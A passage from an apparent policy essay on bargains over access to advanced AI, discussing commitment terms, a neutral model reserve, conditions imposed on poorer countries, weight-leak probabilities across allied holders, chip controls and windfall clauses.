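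The easiest remedy is to let the commitment end when the access does. The cost then becomes *c*/(1 − *dp*), and the country gains whenever *b* is at least *c*, however unreliable the host is. This works for a promise to admit inspectors or control chip exports, but badly for a promise to give up a research programme, which is hard to restart once its engineers have left.

A guaranteed minimum term also lowers the smallest acceptable *b*. If the host could not withdraw access for the first five years, and the yearly chance of survival were 80% after that, the minimum would fall from 2.8*c* to about 1.7*c*. Congress could write such a term into law, with compensation for users if the government broke it. This would be a stronger guarantee than a minister's assurance, though a later Congress could change the law.

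Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem, and the IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. An AI reserve could hold a copy of a model and enough chips to run it, under a neutral operator. The host would have to promise in advance not to use export controls against the reserve, because BIS could otherwise stop it with a letter like the one Anthropic received.

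### Pressure on poorer countries

If a country's hospitals depend on a model, its government can't easily refuse new conditions for keeping access. Belfield accepts that critics could attack his chip agreement, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries by whether they are allowed to have a dangerous capability. Wiaterek and Snoeij favour joint bargaining, which would make a bad offer easier to reject.

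Supporters can reply that safety commitments often serve the recipient too. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many countries outside it adopt these standards because they believe doing so is in their own interest. But they may also feel pressure to adopt them, since foreign banks are wary of countries that the task force lists as failing.

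Conditions are easiest to justify when they address a risk from the technology being shared. A host that provides a model that is good at hacking can fairly ask for secure accounts, reports of misuse and a promise not to pass access on. That risk gives it no reason to ask for a vote at the United Nations or a mining contract. The host should offer translation and letter-writing without conditions, because withholding them from a clinic would not make anyone safer.

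### Leaks

Wider access can also make a system easier to copy or misuse. Users can train another model on its answers, and thieves can copy its weights. Ho and colleagues think this is a particular problem for a Collaborative that defends its members against dangerous AI, because the models most useful for defence may also be the easiest to misuse.

As with Project Glasswing's partners, each extra holder adds to the risk. If organisations in 15 allied countries each held the weights of Belfield's joint model, with the same 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% in a year and 53% over five years. One percent may be optimistic, because when Belfield wrote, no AI company met the level of security that RAND, an American research organisation, considers enough to stop organised criminals.

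A central service avoids the extra copies, but it lets the host cut everyone off. Some of Belfield's optional chip controls have the same drawback. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working is less useful to a smuggler, but the supplier can also disable it after the sale by withholding that permission.

Hosts can reduce this conflict by giving other countries permanent copies of the mid-sized models that hospitals need and offering the best hacking models only through a monitored service with a guaranteed term. Those countries would still lack permanent copies of the most sensitive models, but they would not have to depend on one supplier for everything.

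### Why the leader might refuse

The United States can already withhold chips and models, so a binding bargain would reduce its freedom somewhat. The bargain might also slow American companies. Dennis and colleagues note that redistributing the resources used to develop AI could delay scientific and economic gains for everyone.

Allies that control something scarce are in the strongest position to bargain. Belfield suggests that the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and others could build their own AI project if the United States excluded them. He doubts they would, because the East Asian allies rely on American military protection, but the possibility gives them some leverage.

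Companies may have their own reasons to accept a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to deploy very powerful AI. In the model, joining the clause benefits companies under a wide range of assumptions, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

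OpenAI's history is less encouraging. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. The change shows how a company may reconsider a generous promise as large profits become more plausible, although the limit was not a windfall clause. A pledge would be safer if outsiders could enforce it and the company could not withdraw without their consent.

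The American government has clear reasons to bargain with a country that makes chip equipment, and some reason to bargain with one that smugglers might use to send chips to China. As with Pax Silica, countries like Malawi have little to offer in a trade, so they will probably depend on aid for help with AI.
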